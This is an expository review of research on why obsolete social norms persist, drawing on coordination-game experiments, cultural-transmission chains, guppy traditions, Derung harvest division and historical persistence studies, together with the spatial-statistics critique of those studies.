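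The theory had left open the weight *w* that people give to the group's last choice when they predict its next one. The model fits the observed behaviour best with *w* at 0.75, so people relied much more on what the group had just done than on their own preferences.

In some rounds, B was worth more than A to every member, not counting the points for matching. Groups with strong social payoffs still chose A unanimously in more than 80% of those rounds, compared with about 30% for groups with weak social payoffs. Having a member who persisted with B apparently helped a group switch to it. In ten groups, nobody chose B twice in a row against the majority, and none of those groups switched. However, Smerdon and his co-authors acknowledge that people may be more willing to persist in a group that is already close to switching.

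The researchers then tried two remedies on groups of six with strong social payoffs, the setting in which no small group had moved to B. In the first, members could anonymously post which door they intended to choose, and everyone saw the totals before choosing. The posts were not binding, and every participant broke at least one. Even so, all eight groups moved to B, and the posts switched from A to B at about the time the common values crossed. In the second, four groups saw the common values separately from their own random amounts. They moved only slightly later than the groups with posts and were just as successful in the end.

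The 2016 working paper presents the research mainly as a study of group identity, with the two remedies as promising extras. In the published version, Smerdon and colleagues focus mainly on information about other people's preferences. The abstract no longer mentions identity and refers instead to the strength of social interactions. It reports "clear support for the pluralistic ignorance perspective" over the equilibrium view.

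The working paper's evidence is weaker than that. Posts show what people intend to do, which would help a group under either explanation. A member who knows that the others prefer B still wants to know whether they will choose it this time. Showing the common values is a cleaner test, but only 24 people took part in it.

### Does it help to know what the others want?

The two teams' results seem to contradict each other. A norm survived in the colour game even though everyone knew how preferences were changing, but the norm in the door game collapsed as soon as people could see what the others had to gain.

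*Social conformity under evolving private preferences* (Duffy and Lafky, 2021) reports an experiment that varied the uncertainty. Groups of 12 students at the University of California, Irvine, chose between X and Y for 20 periods, then repeated the game. Each person privately preferred one of the two. If the whole group chose the same action, those who preferred it earned $9. The others earned $3 in half of the groups and $6.43 in the other half. If only part of the group chose an action, its payoff shrank in proportion. The pressure to conform was higher with $6.43, because giving up one's preferred action cost less.

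Everyone preferred X at first. In half of the groups, exactly one person's preference changed to Y each period, so anyone could work out that all 12 preferred Y by period 13. In the other half, there was a 75% chance of such a change each period, so people could only estimate how many had changed.

Of the 24 groups, 22 moved to Y. The other two, both under high pressure, kept choosing X through both games. One had the fixed schedule and the other had the random schedule. Uncertainty about each other's preferences cannot explain why the fixed-schedule group kept choosing X in the last eight periods of each game, because its members could be sure by then that all 12 of them preferred Y.

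Groups with the random schedule switched to Y later, but only because their preferences changed later. When Duffy and Lafky compared groups in which the same number of people had come to prefer Y, the random schedule made no significant difference.

Pressure had a much clearer effect. In the second game, with the fixed schedule, groups under high pressure changed later but more suddenly, which is the pattern Young describes. It took six periods on average for a quarter of the group to choose Y under low pressure, and 10.5 under high pressure. The rest of the change took another four periods under low pressure but only one under high pressure. The high-pressure averages count the group that never moved as moving in period 21.

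The tipping thresholds in the three experiments are too similar to explain why the results differed so much. Under high pressure in Duffy and Lafky's game, someone who prefers Y gains by choosing it once about 40% of the others have. In the door game with strong social payoffs, the threshold is about 44% if B is 20 points ahead, as in the researchers' simulations, and between 41% and 47% for any lead from 10 to 30 points. In the colour game, it is 43%.

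| Game | Group size | What people know about the others' preferences | Others who must move first | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, baseline | 20 | How fast they change | 9 | 0 of 6 |
| Colours, with a poll | 20 | How fast they change, and the poll result | 9 | 5 of 6 |
| Doors, strong social payoffs | 6 | Nothing directly | 3 | 0 of 8 |
| Doors, common values shown | 6 | The value that all share | 3 | 4 of 4 |
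| X and Y, high pressure, random schedule | 12 | How fast they change | 5 | 5 of 6 |
| X and Y, high pressure, fixed schedule | 12 | Exactly how many have changed | 5 | 5 of 6 |

One difference is group size. At similar thresholds, a person in the colour game has to wait for nine others, compared with three in the door game, and nine people are much less likely than three to happen to move in the same round. The colour societies with ten members fit this pattern, since half of them changed without further help. Smerdon and his co-authors found no lasting effect of group size, but they compared sizes only in groups that could not see the common values. Nobody has tested whether showing those values would also lead a group of 20 to change.

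The experiments also differed in what participants were uncertain about. Duffy and Lafky's participants always knew that preferences were moving towards Y and roughly how far they had moved. The people behind the two doors did not know that anything had changed for the group as a whole. It seems that a group can change its behaviour when its members don't know exactly how far preferences have shifted, but stays where it is when they don't know about the shift at all.

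Timing may also matter. When the screen shows the common values, the whole group sees B overtake A in the same round, which gives everyone an obvious moment to switch. In the colour game, preferences change one person at a time, so no single period stands out as the time to switch. The poll created such a moment, which would explain why it worked so well among people who already knew how preferences were changing.

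Duffy and Lafky point out that people in the colour game meet, earn and learn in pairs, whereas in their own game everyone sees the group's total after each period. Deviations are therefore less visible in the colour game. This is probably not the main reason the results differ, because fast feedback did not help the colour societies.

The experiments support both explanations, but for different situations. A small group can keep an obsolete norm because its members don't know about a shift, and would drop it if they did. In a larger group, or under strong pressure, the norm can survive even when everyone knows what the others want, because people also need a reason to think that the others will move now. One group stuck to X when all 12 members could be certain of the others' preferences, so the claim that uncertainty about preferences is crucial is too strong as a general rule. Information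 may still matter in the colour game, where four of six societies changed after reading about preferences that they could have worked out for themselves.

### Norms of cooperation

In all of these games, people want to follow once enough others have moved. Cooperation is different because each person is tempted to leave the effort to the rest. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, studied cooperation over 30 days with 286 people in Spain. Each day, participants joined a new group of six, received 100 points each and decided how many to give up. If the group gave up at least 300 points, everyone kept the rest of their own. If it fell short, they all risked losing everything they had left. The risk was 90% for 14 days and 60% for another 14, with the order varying between participants.

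When the risk rose, average contributions went from 46.7 to 52.3 points overnight, matching the level of people who had faced the high risk from the start. When the risk fell, the norm of contributing briefly outlasted the high risk. Contributions dropped only part of the way to the usual low-risk level, from 51.9 to 49.3, and then declined by about a third of a point per day. At that rate, the remaining excess would disappear in about eight days.

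People also adjusted less fully to the higher risk than the averages suggest. Under the 90% risk, groups of people who had started with low risk reached the target 67% of the time, compared with 82% for those who had started with high risk. The two orders were tested in separate sessions, one in June and one in September, so some of these differences may come from who took part, although the researchers found no difference between the two samples at the outset.

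Participants also said how much they would give under different beliefs about their group. If most of the others gave little and thought that little was enough, the average answer was 33.9 points. It rose to 43.6 if the others gave a lot but did not think people should, and to 48.7 if the others gave little but thought people should give a lot. Beliefs about what others approved of thus influenced the answers more than beliefs about what others did. This could slow the decline of a norm, since even after people see contributions fall, they may still believe that others expect them to contribute.

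Contributing continued to benefit the group throughout this experiment. If six people each give 50 points, each keeps 50 for certain. If nobody gives anything and the risk of losing everything is 60%, each has a 40% chance of keeping 100 points, or 40 points on average. The group would gain by dropping the norm only if the risk fell below 50%. Szekely and colleagues call for research on that case, in which a norm of cooperation might become harmful.

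In *Emergence of Inefficient Social Norms*, Diekmann, Ries and Przepiorka (2022) tested a change in payoffs that makes the old norm inferior. They presented preliminary results from 184 people in Leipzig, who played about 70 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner. In this game both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain at the other's expense by defecting. Mutual cooperation paid 30 points each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 40 points in some rounds and 60 in others, while the cooperator got 10. Taking turns to defect would therefore earn each player an average of 25 points per round when defecting paid 40, which is less than cooperating, but 35 when it paid 60, which is more.

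Some pairs began with the payoffs that favour cooperation and others with those that favour taking turns, and the payoffs switched halfway through. Pairs that had learned to cooperate mostly kept cooperating when taking turns would have paid more, while pairs that had started with the other payoffs readily changed to cooperation. The researchers had expected both habits to persist, and taking turns to persist more, because it had been the strongest norm in one of their earlier studies.

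A history of cooperation may not be the main reason so few pairs took turns. Four of 30 pairs with that history did, compared with eight of 33 that had faced the new payoffs from the beginning, and chance could easily account for the difference. To take turns, two people have to settle who goes first and then trust each other to alternate, which cooperation doesn't require, and they gain only 5 extra points per round.

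## Why do newcomers take up a norm whose reason has gone?

In most of these experiments, the people who kept the old norm had learned it while it was still beneficial. Outside the laboratory, newcomers also replace members who leave, so one might expect an obsolete norm to disappear along with the people who remember what it was for.

Suppose that a group's ten founders all play A after the payoff shift. When two people meet, each now gets 1 if both play A, 3 if both play B, and 0 if they play differently. The founders leave one at a time, and a newcomer replaces each. The first newcomer meets nine people playing A, and plays A because it gets 1 from each meeting while B would get 0. The second newcomer also meets nine people playing A, eight founders and the first newcomer, and so plays A too. After ten replacements, the founders have all gone, everyone still plays A, and no one in the group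 has ever got more than 1 from a meeting.

Newcomers take up A partly because they arrive one at a time. If four people who are used to playing B join together, each of them has three partners out of nine who also play B. They average 1 per meeting by keeping to B and 0.67 by changing to A. The six older members now have four partners each who play B, so they gain even more by switching to B. If the same four people had arrived separately, with time to settle in between, each would have given up B.

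This arithmetic depends on newcomers gaining from matching. Several experiments have tested whether a tradition also outlasts its founders when matching brings little or no gain.

### Traditions planted in the laboratory

Jacobs and Campbell pioneered the method in 1961, using an illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move a few centimetres. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) describes the procedure. Participants estimated the movement aloud after hearing the experimenters' confederates give greatly exaggerated figures. The experimenters then replaced the group's members one by one, counting each replacement as a generation. The exaggeration lasted about four or five generations after the last confederate had left, and then the estimates returned to those of groups that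 had never had confederates.

Nothing in this task rewarded agreement, and newcomers could see the light for themselves. Suppose newcomers keep four fifths of the exaggeration they hear and correct the rest from what they see. In a simple chain, about a third of the exaggeration remains after five newcomers and a tenth after ten. In the coordination game, by contrast, each newcomer adopts A completely, so the norm does not weaken.

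Jacobs and Campbell concluded that a belief must have some inherent value to persist. They thought social influence alone was too weak to withstand "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction", as Caldwell and Eve (2014) report in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*. That seems right for their experiment with the light but too strong in general, because a practice with no inherent value can still be worth learning if others use it. In *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties* (Caldwell and Smith, 2012), people communicated by drawing while newcomers replaced the most experienced members of each group. The signs soon became so arbitrary that experienced members of different groups could not understand each other's, yet newcomers adopted their own group's signs.

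How a group introduces a tradition also affects how long it lasts. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 1977 study in which Lynne Zucker repeated the light experiment with instructions that emphasised membership of an organisation, and newcomers copied the exaggerated estimates more faithfully. In a study by Schotter and Sopher (2003), successive pairs played a game that paid only if both players chose the same option, though each preferred a different one. Pairs who received advice from their predecessors formed conventions that lasted a long time and then changed quickly, whereas choices kept fluctuating among pairs who saw only the record of earlier choices and payoffs.

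Difficult traditions are less likely to last. In 1971, Weick and Gilfillan taught groups strategies for solving a task and then replaced the members. According to Caldwell and Eve, an effective strategy passed faithfully through several generations, while groups quickly dropped a more complicated one. A norm that has lost its use may therefore last longer if it takes little effort, as the handshake does.

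Newcomers can also help a group find the better option. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004), groups of four chose together between red anagrams, which paid each member 10 cents, and blue ones, which paid 25 cents but made the group wait before its next choice. A newcomer replaced the longest-serving member every 12 minutes. An anagram took about a minute, so red earned each member about 10 cents a minute, while blue earned about 6 with a three-minute wait, 8 with a two-minute wait and 12.5 with a one-minute wait. With the three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With the two shorter waits, where the difference in earnings was smaller, groups varied more and sometimes swung towards the option that earned less per minute.

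These groups discussed every choice and saw their earnings at once, and nobody had to switch alone. When people cannot tell how well an alternative will pay, they copy more. Caldwell and Eve asked chains of five people to build towers from spaghetti and modelling clay, and paid them by height. Each person saw photographs of the previous two towers. For the first person in a chain, these were towers that the experimenter had built to one of two designs. Half the chains expected their towers to undergo structural tests before being measured. No tests took place, so the payoffs were the same for everyone.

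The researchers scored each tower out of four for its likeness to the original design. Among the last three builders, who had never seen the originals, the average was about 2.2 in chains where builders expected tests and 1.25 in chains where they didn't. Without that expectation, the later towers were no closer to their own chain's original design than to the other one. Caldwell and Eve had also expected builders to abandon the worse design faster when payoffs were predictable, but found no clear sign of this.

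Some useless practices may last because they look as if they should work. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* reports an experiment in which costly, ineffective solutions persisted because of visual similarity. According to the paper, most laboratory studies give people immediate and accurate payoffs, which makes improvement look easier than it often is.

### Guppies on the long way round

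Guppies provide some of the clearest evidence that a wasteful tradition can outlast its founders. Kevin Laland and Kerry Williams trained small groups to take one of two routes to food, then gradually replaced the trained fish with untrained ones. The shoals still strongly preferred the founders' route three days after the last founder had gone, according to *Fishy culture in a changing world* (Brown and Webster, 2025). In *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy* (1998), Laland and Williams trained some founders to take a roundabout route that used more energy than the direct one, and the untrained fish that replaced them also kept to it.

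The long route may have been less wasteful than it looks, because a guppy that leaves its shoal to take a short cut is more exposed to predators. Bates and Chappell (2002) repeated the experiment and again found that untrained fish took the long route when tested as a group. They concluded that the effect depends on shoaling. If so, the guppies resemble players in a coordination game, although the long route was inferior from the start and not a norm that had become obsolete.

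In *Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy* (Brown and Laland, 2002), untrained guppies learned to escape through the same route as their trained companions. This arbitrary preference disappeared once the trained fish were removed, and the remaining guppies used both escape routes equally often. They kept the useful skill, though, and still escaped faster than fish that had never had trained companions.

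In wild fish, traditions pass on through overlap between old and new members. French grunts, a reef fish, seldom live beyond two years, but they have kept the same daytime resting places for at least three. Grunts that researchers moved to a new site adopted the local route to the feeding grounds if residents were present, but kept roughly to their headings from home if the residents had been removed. Brown and Webster warn that such traditions could become traps if conditions at the feeding or breeding grounds change.

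Inexperienced newcomers can also disrupt a tradition. In *Naïve individuals promote collective exploration in homing pigeons*, pairs of birds developed a route together. A newly introduced bird was at first more likely than its experienced partner to start exploring, but the two soon led equally often. A newcomer may therefore be most useful soon after it joins a group with an outdated route.

### How the reason gets lost

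People can pass on a rule without passing on the reason for it. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols, 2025) suggests that two weak habits are enough to turn advice into a prohibition. Teachers like to be brief, so they sometimes say "don't eat the berries" without adding that the berries are poisonous. Learners who hear only "don't" tend to take it as a rule. They can't pass on a reason they never heard, so each omission also affects everyone who later learns from them.

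To test this, they told American adults about an island where purple berries are poisonous to imaginary creatures called Glerks. Participants wrote what a Glerk parent would tell a child. Each person in the next generation read one of these messages, chosen at random, and wrote their own, and so on for four generations. Other versions replaced the berries with rivers, trees, bushes or caves.

Bare instructions became more common with each generation. Nobody in the original text had forbidden anything, but agreement that the action was forbidden rose. On a scale from 1 to 6, it averaged 3.48 among people who had read only the original text and 4.32 by the fourth generation. Agreement that Glerks were punished for the action rose from 3.21 to 3.82. These are moderate changes, from just below the middle of the scale to mild agreement.

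In a second study, the original text said only that Glerks disliked the berries and thought them "icky". People who received a bare instruction rated eating the berries 1.25 points more forbidden than people who received an instruction with a reason, which supports the proposed mechanism. The average "unsafe" rating also rose from 2.68 in the first generation of participants to 4.62 in the fourth, although the original text had mentioned no danger.

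Another set of chains started with only the rule that Glerks were not allowed to eat the berries, and no reason for it. The rule survived, with an average "forbidden" rating of 4.93 in the fourth generation, but the share of messages that gave no reason fell from 91% to 63%. Many people had assumed that a forbidden berry must be dangerous, and told the next learner so. So a reason that someone sincerely gives for a norm may be a guess that was added after the norm began.

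Partington and colleagues apply their account to the handshake. If it began as a way to show that one was unarmed, generations of parents could have told their children to shake hands without saying why. But the experiments did not change the payoffs. In the main study, the berries stayed poisonous throughout, so avoiding them was still good advice in the fourth generation, and participants continued to rate them as unsafe. Extending the results to obsolete norms is therefore an inference.

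Newcomers who learn a rule without its reason will plausibly keep following it after the reason has gone. A Glerk who knows the berries were poisonous can start eating them on hearing that the poison has gone, but one who knows only the rule has no reason to connect that news with it. Glerks who obey the rule also never taste the berries, so they can't discover the change that way. The study that comes closest to this situation started with berries that were dangerous only to another group, the Hibbles, so Glerks had never had a reason to avoid them. In the first generation, the average rating of how forbidden it was for Glerks to eat the berries was only 1.39, but it rose by about 0.63 points per generation. By the fourth, 44% of messages simply told Glerks not to eat them.

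Losing the reason could also make a norm easier to abandon, as Partington and colleagues point out, because people who cannot say what a rule is for may struggle to defend it. To test which effect is stronger, researchers could announce halfway along a chain that the berries had become harmless, then compare learners who knew the original reason with those who did not.

### Sensible copying, late change

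Copying can delay change even when nobody gains from acting like the others. In *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022) model a world that occasionally switches between two states. A person earns 1 for the action that suits the current state and 0 for the other, whatever anyone else does. Each newcomer sees a few past actions and can then pay a cost *c* to check the state before choosing. The same model describes a group in which newcomers replace a fixed share of the members each period.

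If conditions rarely change, most of the people a newcomer sees are doing what suits current conditions, and copying them saves the effort of checking. Just after a change, however, nearly everyone is still doing what suited the old conditions.

A simple version of the model shows how the delay arises. Each newcomer sees two actions from the previous generation, copies them if they agree, and checks if they differ. Checking leads to the right action 90% of the time. If a share *x* of one generation takes the newly right action, the share in the next is

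*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*) × 0.9.

The new action takes eight generations to spread from 0.1% to 10% of the group, and only five more to reach 84%. At first almost every newcomer sees two people following the old consensus and has no reason to check. As dissenters become more common, more newcomers see a mixed pair, check, and become dissenters themselves. Lévy and colleagues call this a "snowball" effect and find the same pattern in their general model when the state changes very rarely.

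A group could not follow this simple rule forever. While the old state lasts, the share of dissenters falls to about a fifth of its size each generation, but after the state flips, the share grows only 1.8-fold per generation. Each further generation of stability therefore adds nearly three generations to the later delay. Lévy and colleagues show that such a group would eventually settle on one action regardless of the state. Newcomers could then learn nothing about the state from others' actions and would do better to check it themselves. So in equilibrium, some newcomers check even when everyone they see agrees.

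The benefit of copying can disappear entirely. Suppose that newcomers see one or two past actions, and that checking lowers their payoff by *c* and gives a simple answer that is right with probability π. People copy until copying is no better than checking, so the average payoff is π − *c*, the same as if they could see nobody else and always checked. More accurate checks can lengthen the delay before an outdated norm changes, because they make people's actions so uniform that newcomers seldom see a dissenter.

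Real groups seem to do better than this. Mesoudi and Whiten describe experiments by Kameda and Nakanishi in which people searched for a rabbit in one of two places. Some participants searched for themselves while others copied, and copying increased when searching cost more, as theory predicts. But in a second experiment, groups that could copy did better than groups that could not, because people switched flexibly between searching and copying.

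In Lévy and colleagues' model, a newcomer who checks and learns that the state has changed switches at once, but in the handshake game a newcomer who knew just as much would still have to wait for the others to switch.

### When the group rewards conformity

Copying the majority does not necessarily preserve what the majority does. If all learners share even a slight bias, each generation moves the tradition a little in the same direction, as happened with the point of light. Thomas Morgan and Bill Thompson had earlier found that such biases tend to outweigh conformist copying unless it is strong. In *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024) then asked what could sustain a tradition despite these biases.

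In the first model, people also tend to copy those who do well. Behaviour is represented by a number, such as the amount given to a common fund. The group's average settles between the value with the highest payoff and the value that people's shared bias favours. The pull towards the highest-payoff value is *N*/*v*<sub>f</sub>, where *N* is the number of people each learner observes and *v*<sub>f</sub> is larger when straying from that value reduces the payoff less. The pull towards the favoured value is 1/*v*<sub>p</sub>, where *v*<sub>p</sub> is larger when the bias is weaker. With *N* = 10, *v*<sub>f</sub> = 50 and *v*<sub>p</sub> = 5, the two pulls are equal and the group settles halfway. The group's starting point does not affect where it settles, so in this model an old tradition can delay adjustment to new payoffs but cannot prevent it.

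In the second model, groups reinforce their norms, so people do better when their behaviour is typical of their own group and distinguishes it from others. This may be because groups punish atypical behaviour, or simply because typical members deal with each other more easily. If the shared bias is not too strong, groups settle permanently on different values, which depend on where each group started relative to the others.

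This explains why groups stay different from each other better than it explains why a particular old practice survives, since most groups in the model moved away from where they began. It also applies only to behaviour that marks membership, such as dress or accent. For norms that serve a practical purpose, Manning and colleagues expect reinforcement to slow adaptation without changing the eventual outcome. They expect norms with neither function to drift towards whatever people's shared bias favours.

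An obsolete norm could last if it became a sign of group membership. Newcomers would then have a reason to learn it other than its original purpose, and the group would gain by dropping it only if members could recognise each other just as well by a less burdensome sign.

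## What does the record of real societies show?

Researchers don't control the payoffs in real societies, and a norm may be much older than any record of why it began. Recent changes are easier to study because researchers can ask the people who follow a norm what they now think of it. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, which studied the Derung, a people of about 7,000 in the mountains of Yunnan in south-western China.

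### Sharing the harvest in a Derung village

Derung households often farm a plot together and then divide the crop. In the villages upstream, each household traditionally took an equal share, even if one had sent more workers than another. Downstream, households took one share for each regular worker they sent. Suppose one household sends two workers, another sends one, and they harvest 50 kg of grain. Each household gets 25 kg under the upstream rule, while the downstream rule gives about 33 kg to the first and 17 kg to the second.

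Yan and colleagues worked in Dizhengdang, the village furthest upstream, where land and labour have both become more valuable. Between 2002 and 2005, a government programme turned 97% of the area's farmland back into forest. A road reached the village in 2006, and a tunnel opened in 2014 kept it passable in winter. Yan explains in ASU News' *New research* that villagers could now earn wages, run businesses or put up tourists, so they gave up more by spending a day in a shared field. Under the upstream rule, a household that sends an extra worker still gets nothing extra in return.

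Of 31 partnerships that had divided a harvest, 20 had still followed the rule of dividing it equally by household, 15 of them without discussing it. The rule is probably more common than in this sample, because the researchers deliberately looked for exceptions.

Yan and colleagues also had villagers play an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The players divided 50 jin (25 kg) of rice, described as the harvest from a shared field, and did not know who their partners were. In one version, the proposer's household had contributed two workers and the other household one. Dividing by labour would have given the other household 17 jin. Of the 21 proposers, 12 offered half the rice, and one offered more.

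These offers did not match what people thought best, as the table shows.

| What the researchers recorded | Equal shares by household |
|---|---|
| Real harvests | 20 of 31 (65%) |
| Offers from players with twice the labour | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| The rule people would choose for the whole village | 13 of 33 (39%) |
| People's guesses at what most villagers thought best in the game | 16 of 72 (22%) |
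| People's own views of what was best in the game | 13 of 72 (18%) |

In the game, 52 of 72 people thought division by labour was best, and 51 of 72 guessed correctly that most others agreed. Pluralistic ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the norm.

Fear of disapproval does not explain it well either. When the researchers asked how other villagers would react to someone who proposed dividing by labour, 57 of 60 people said that nobody would mind or that they didn't know. When asked about a partner who wanted a larger share, 15 of 17 people said they would agree, would not be upset and would keep farming together. In the game, 19 of 20 responders would accept 17 jin, and the same number would accept 25.

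Eight proposers preferred to divide according to labour and believed that most others did too, but still offered half. All eight gave tradition as their reason. One said, "When we do things, we do what we have always been doing." According to ASU News, this surprised Yan, who had expected material gain, moral belief or fear of sanctions to explain the norm.

The game is close to a clean test of tradition bias, since the players were anonymous and proposers kept less rice if they offered half. But the outcome also depended on the responder, and Yan and colleagues have no direct data on what proposers expected responders to accept. A proposer who offered 25 jin kept 25, while one who offered 17 kept 33 if the responder accepted and nothing otherwise. If half was sure to be accepted, offering 17 yielded more rice on average only when the chance of acceptance was above 25/33, or about 76%. The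 actual rate was 95%, but a proposer who feared a refusal one time in three had good reason to offer half. No proposer mentioned this fear, and villagers widely agree that refusing a neighbour's request would be awkward.

The sample also had only 21 proposers, so the share of villagers who would offer half could plausibly range from about 34% to 78%. People who guessed the majority view correctly may not have been sure of it. Their guesses mostly followed their own preferences rather than those of the people they farmed with, so they may have stuck to the usual rule because they were uncertain.

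The evidence on disapproval comes mainly from hypothetical questions. Eleven partnerships had departed from equal shares. In ten, one household gave its partner more, sometimes by putting extra crops in the partner's basket despite the partner's objections. In the eleventh, both partners suggested giving more to the household that had done more work. None of these households had insisted on a larger share for itself, so the study can't show how a partner would really have reacted to such a demand.

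It is less clear that the rule is obsolete. Equal shares favour households with few workers, so some might lose if the rule were replaced, and 13 of 33 people would have kept it for the village as a whole. The researchers inferred from the new conditions that the rule had become more burdensome, but did not measure what each household would gain or lose by replacing it. The study is stronger evidence that people will follow a rule they would rather replace than that everyone would be better off without it.

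### Norms traced back over centuries

Economists have looked for the survival of much older norms by comparing what people in a place did long ago with what their descendants do now. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tested an idea that the economist Ester Boserup proposed in 1970. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with looking after children, so where people used ploughs, men tended to work in the fields and women in the home. Boserup thought that beliefs about women's proper place grew out of this division of labour, and the paper examined whether those beliefs had outlasted it.

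"On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" uses records of whether each of 1,265 ethnic groups traditionally used the plough. It matches these groups to 7,612 present-day languages and uses a population map to estimate the share of each country's people whose ancestors ploughed. It then compares 165 countries, allowing for income and for historical conditions such as climate and political development. Where everyone's ancestors had ploughed, the share of women in the labour force in 2000 was about 12 percentage points lower than where nobody's had, against an average across countries of 51%. The share of firms with a woman among the owners was about 15 points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament was about 5 points lower.

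Societies that already restricted women might have been readier to adopt the plough, which would reverse the explanation. To check this, Alesina and colleagues predicted plough use from how well the land suited different crops. Wheat, barley and rye benefit more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, and soil and climate largely determine which of these crops will grow, whatever people believe about women. The results were consistent with the original ones.

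"On the Origins of Gender Roles: Women and the Plough" compares children of immigrants in the United States and Europe who grew up under the same laws and in the same labour markets. Those whose ancestors used the plough held less equal views of gender roles, and the women were less likely to be in the labour force. This suggests that families pass on some of the difference as beliefs. But it does not rule out coordination, because the children may still depend on the approval of relatives and neighbours with the same background.

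In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth examined whether the persecution of Jews in Germany persisted in the same places over almost 600 years. When the Black Death arrived in 1348–50, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and the inhabitants of many towns murdered their Jewish neighbours. The study covers 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and between the world wars, and 72% of them had a pogrom during the plague. In the towns with plague-era pogroms, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely as in the other towns, and the Nazi Party's share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high. People there also sent more letters to an antisemitic Nazi newspaper.

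These ratios make the relationship look stronger than it is. Only about 20 of the towns had any attacks in the 1920s. The correlations between medieval pogroms and six measures of modern antisemitism range from about 0.1 to 0.23, so the pogroms on their own account for at most about 5% of the variation in any measure. Some of the modern measures are also unrelated to each other. A lasting local hatred would probably show up in both the Nazi vote in 1928 and attacks on synagogues in 1938, but the correlation between them is −0.02. That comparison may be uninformative, because the Nazi leadership directed much of the violence in 1938, and attackers damaged or destroyed about 90% of the synagogues in the sample.

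Antisemitism persisted less in trading cities, such as members of the Hanseatic League in northern Germany, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. One possible reason is that hostility to outsiders harms a trading city more, which would mean payoffs still had some influence. Another is that growing cities took in many newcomers at once and, as in the handshake game, people who arrive together with a different habit are more likely to keep it than people who arrive one by one. Voigtländer and Voth see some support for both explanations.

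Alesina and colleagues cite work by Pauline Grosjean that traces the culture of honour in the American South, where men were expected to answer insults with violence, to a herding tradition among Scots-Irish settlers. In 2021 Giuliano and Nunn reported that tradition matters less to people whose ancestors lived in climates that varied more from one generation to the next. Their reasoning resembles Lévy and colleagues' model, in which copying is advantageous when conditions rarely change.

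### Is it history or geography?

These studies count each country or town as a separate piece of evidence, but neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. Suppose 100 places fall into five regions, and all the places in a region have the same customs. If one coin toss decides whether a region has an old custom and another decides whether it has a modern one, the two customs will match perfectly, or be perfectly opposed, across the regions about 6% of the time. Someone who treated the 100 places as independent would think such a pattern almost impossible unless the customs were connected.

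The economist Morgan Kelly has argued since 2019 that many findings about persistence may arise because neighbouring places resemble each other. *The standard errors of persistence* (Kelly, 2019) examined 27 studies from leading journals and found that unusually strong statistical results often came from data in which neighbouring places were very similar. Kelly's *Understanding Persistence* then added simple controls for geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

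Conley and Kelly (2024) develop the argument most fully in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and generated two unrelated variables, each with similar values in nearby towns. A standard test should find a significant relationship between unrelated variables about 5% of the time, but here it found one 38% of the time.

One re-examination of 30 published studies took a main result from each and, for most of them, replaced the historical variable with random maps that were about as patchy as the real one. In the study of how historical plough use affected women's employment, 30% of the random maps appeared to have a significant effect, so the test would often find an effect of the plough even if there were none.

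Conley and Kelly's remedy first allows for smooth variation across the map, such as a gradual change from north to south. It then groups the observations into a few large regions, usually four, and bases the estimate of uncertainty on differences between them. The table shows the results for three of the studies. A p-value is the chance of finding a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if no real one exists, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

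| Finding | Original p-value | With simple geographical trends | With both parts of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plough use and women's employment | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Variable ancestral climate and tradition | 0.011 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level. The pogrom result is more robust than the plough result, since adding simple trends does not change it. The climate result is hard to judge because it looks much weaker with one set of geographical controls than with the other.

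A p-value above 0.05 does not show that history had no effect. With four regions, the usual test statistic has to exceed 3.2 to count as significant, compared with 1.96 in a large independent sample, so a real effect of moderate size could easily miss that threshold. Conley and Kelly accept that their method may be more cautious than necessary and say they do not want to disprove any particular study. They write that the effects of history may be large or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

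The original studies contain partial answers to this criticism. Alesina and colleagues found similar results when they compared people within the same country and even within the same district, which removes broad differences such as those between Africa and Europe. Conley and Kelly re-tested only the comparison between countries, and point out that a problem with one result need not affect the others in the same paper. The evidence from children of immigrants is a less complete answer. The children live in the same place, but their parents came from countries that resemble neighbouring countries, so the geographical pattern can still be present in the data. Similarly, Voigtländer and Voth's six measures of antisemitism all rely on the same map of medieval pogroms, so they do not amount to six independent confirmations.

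Researchers on the other side have since accepted that the danger is real. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) provides software for detecting and correcting one severe form of the problem, in which a variable drifts across the map much as a random walk drifts over time. Voth co-wrote the pogrom study, and Becker co-wrote another of the 30 that Conley and Kelly re-examined. Their article explains a method and does not defend those earlier results, so the disagreement about particular findings remains open.

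### Would anyone gain by changing?

Even a secure correlation across centuries shows only that a difference between places has lasted. It does not show that a norm is obsolete, because the difference can last while the norm changes everywhere. Suppose 20% of women in a country with a history of ploughing once worked outside the home, compared with 40% in a country without one, and the figures are now 50% and 62%. Ancestral plough use still predicts a 12-point gap, although both countries have largely abandoned the old norm.

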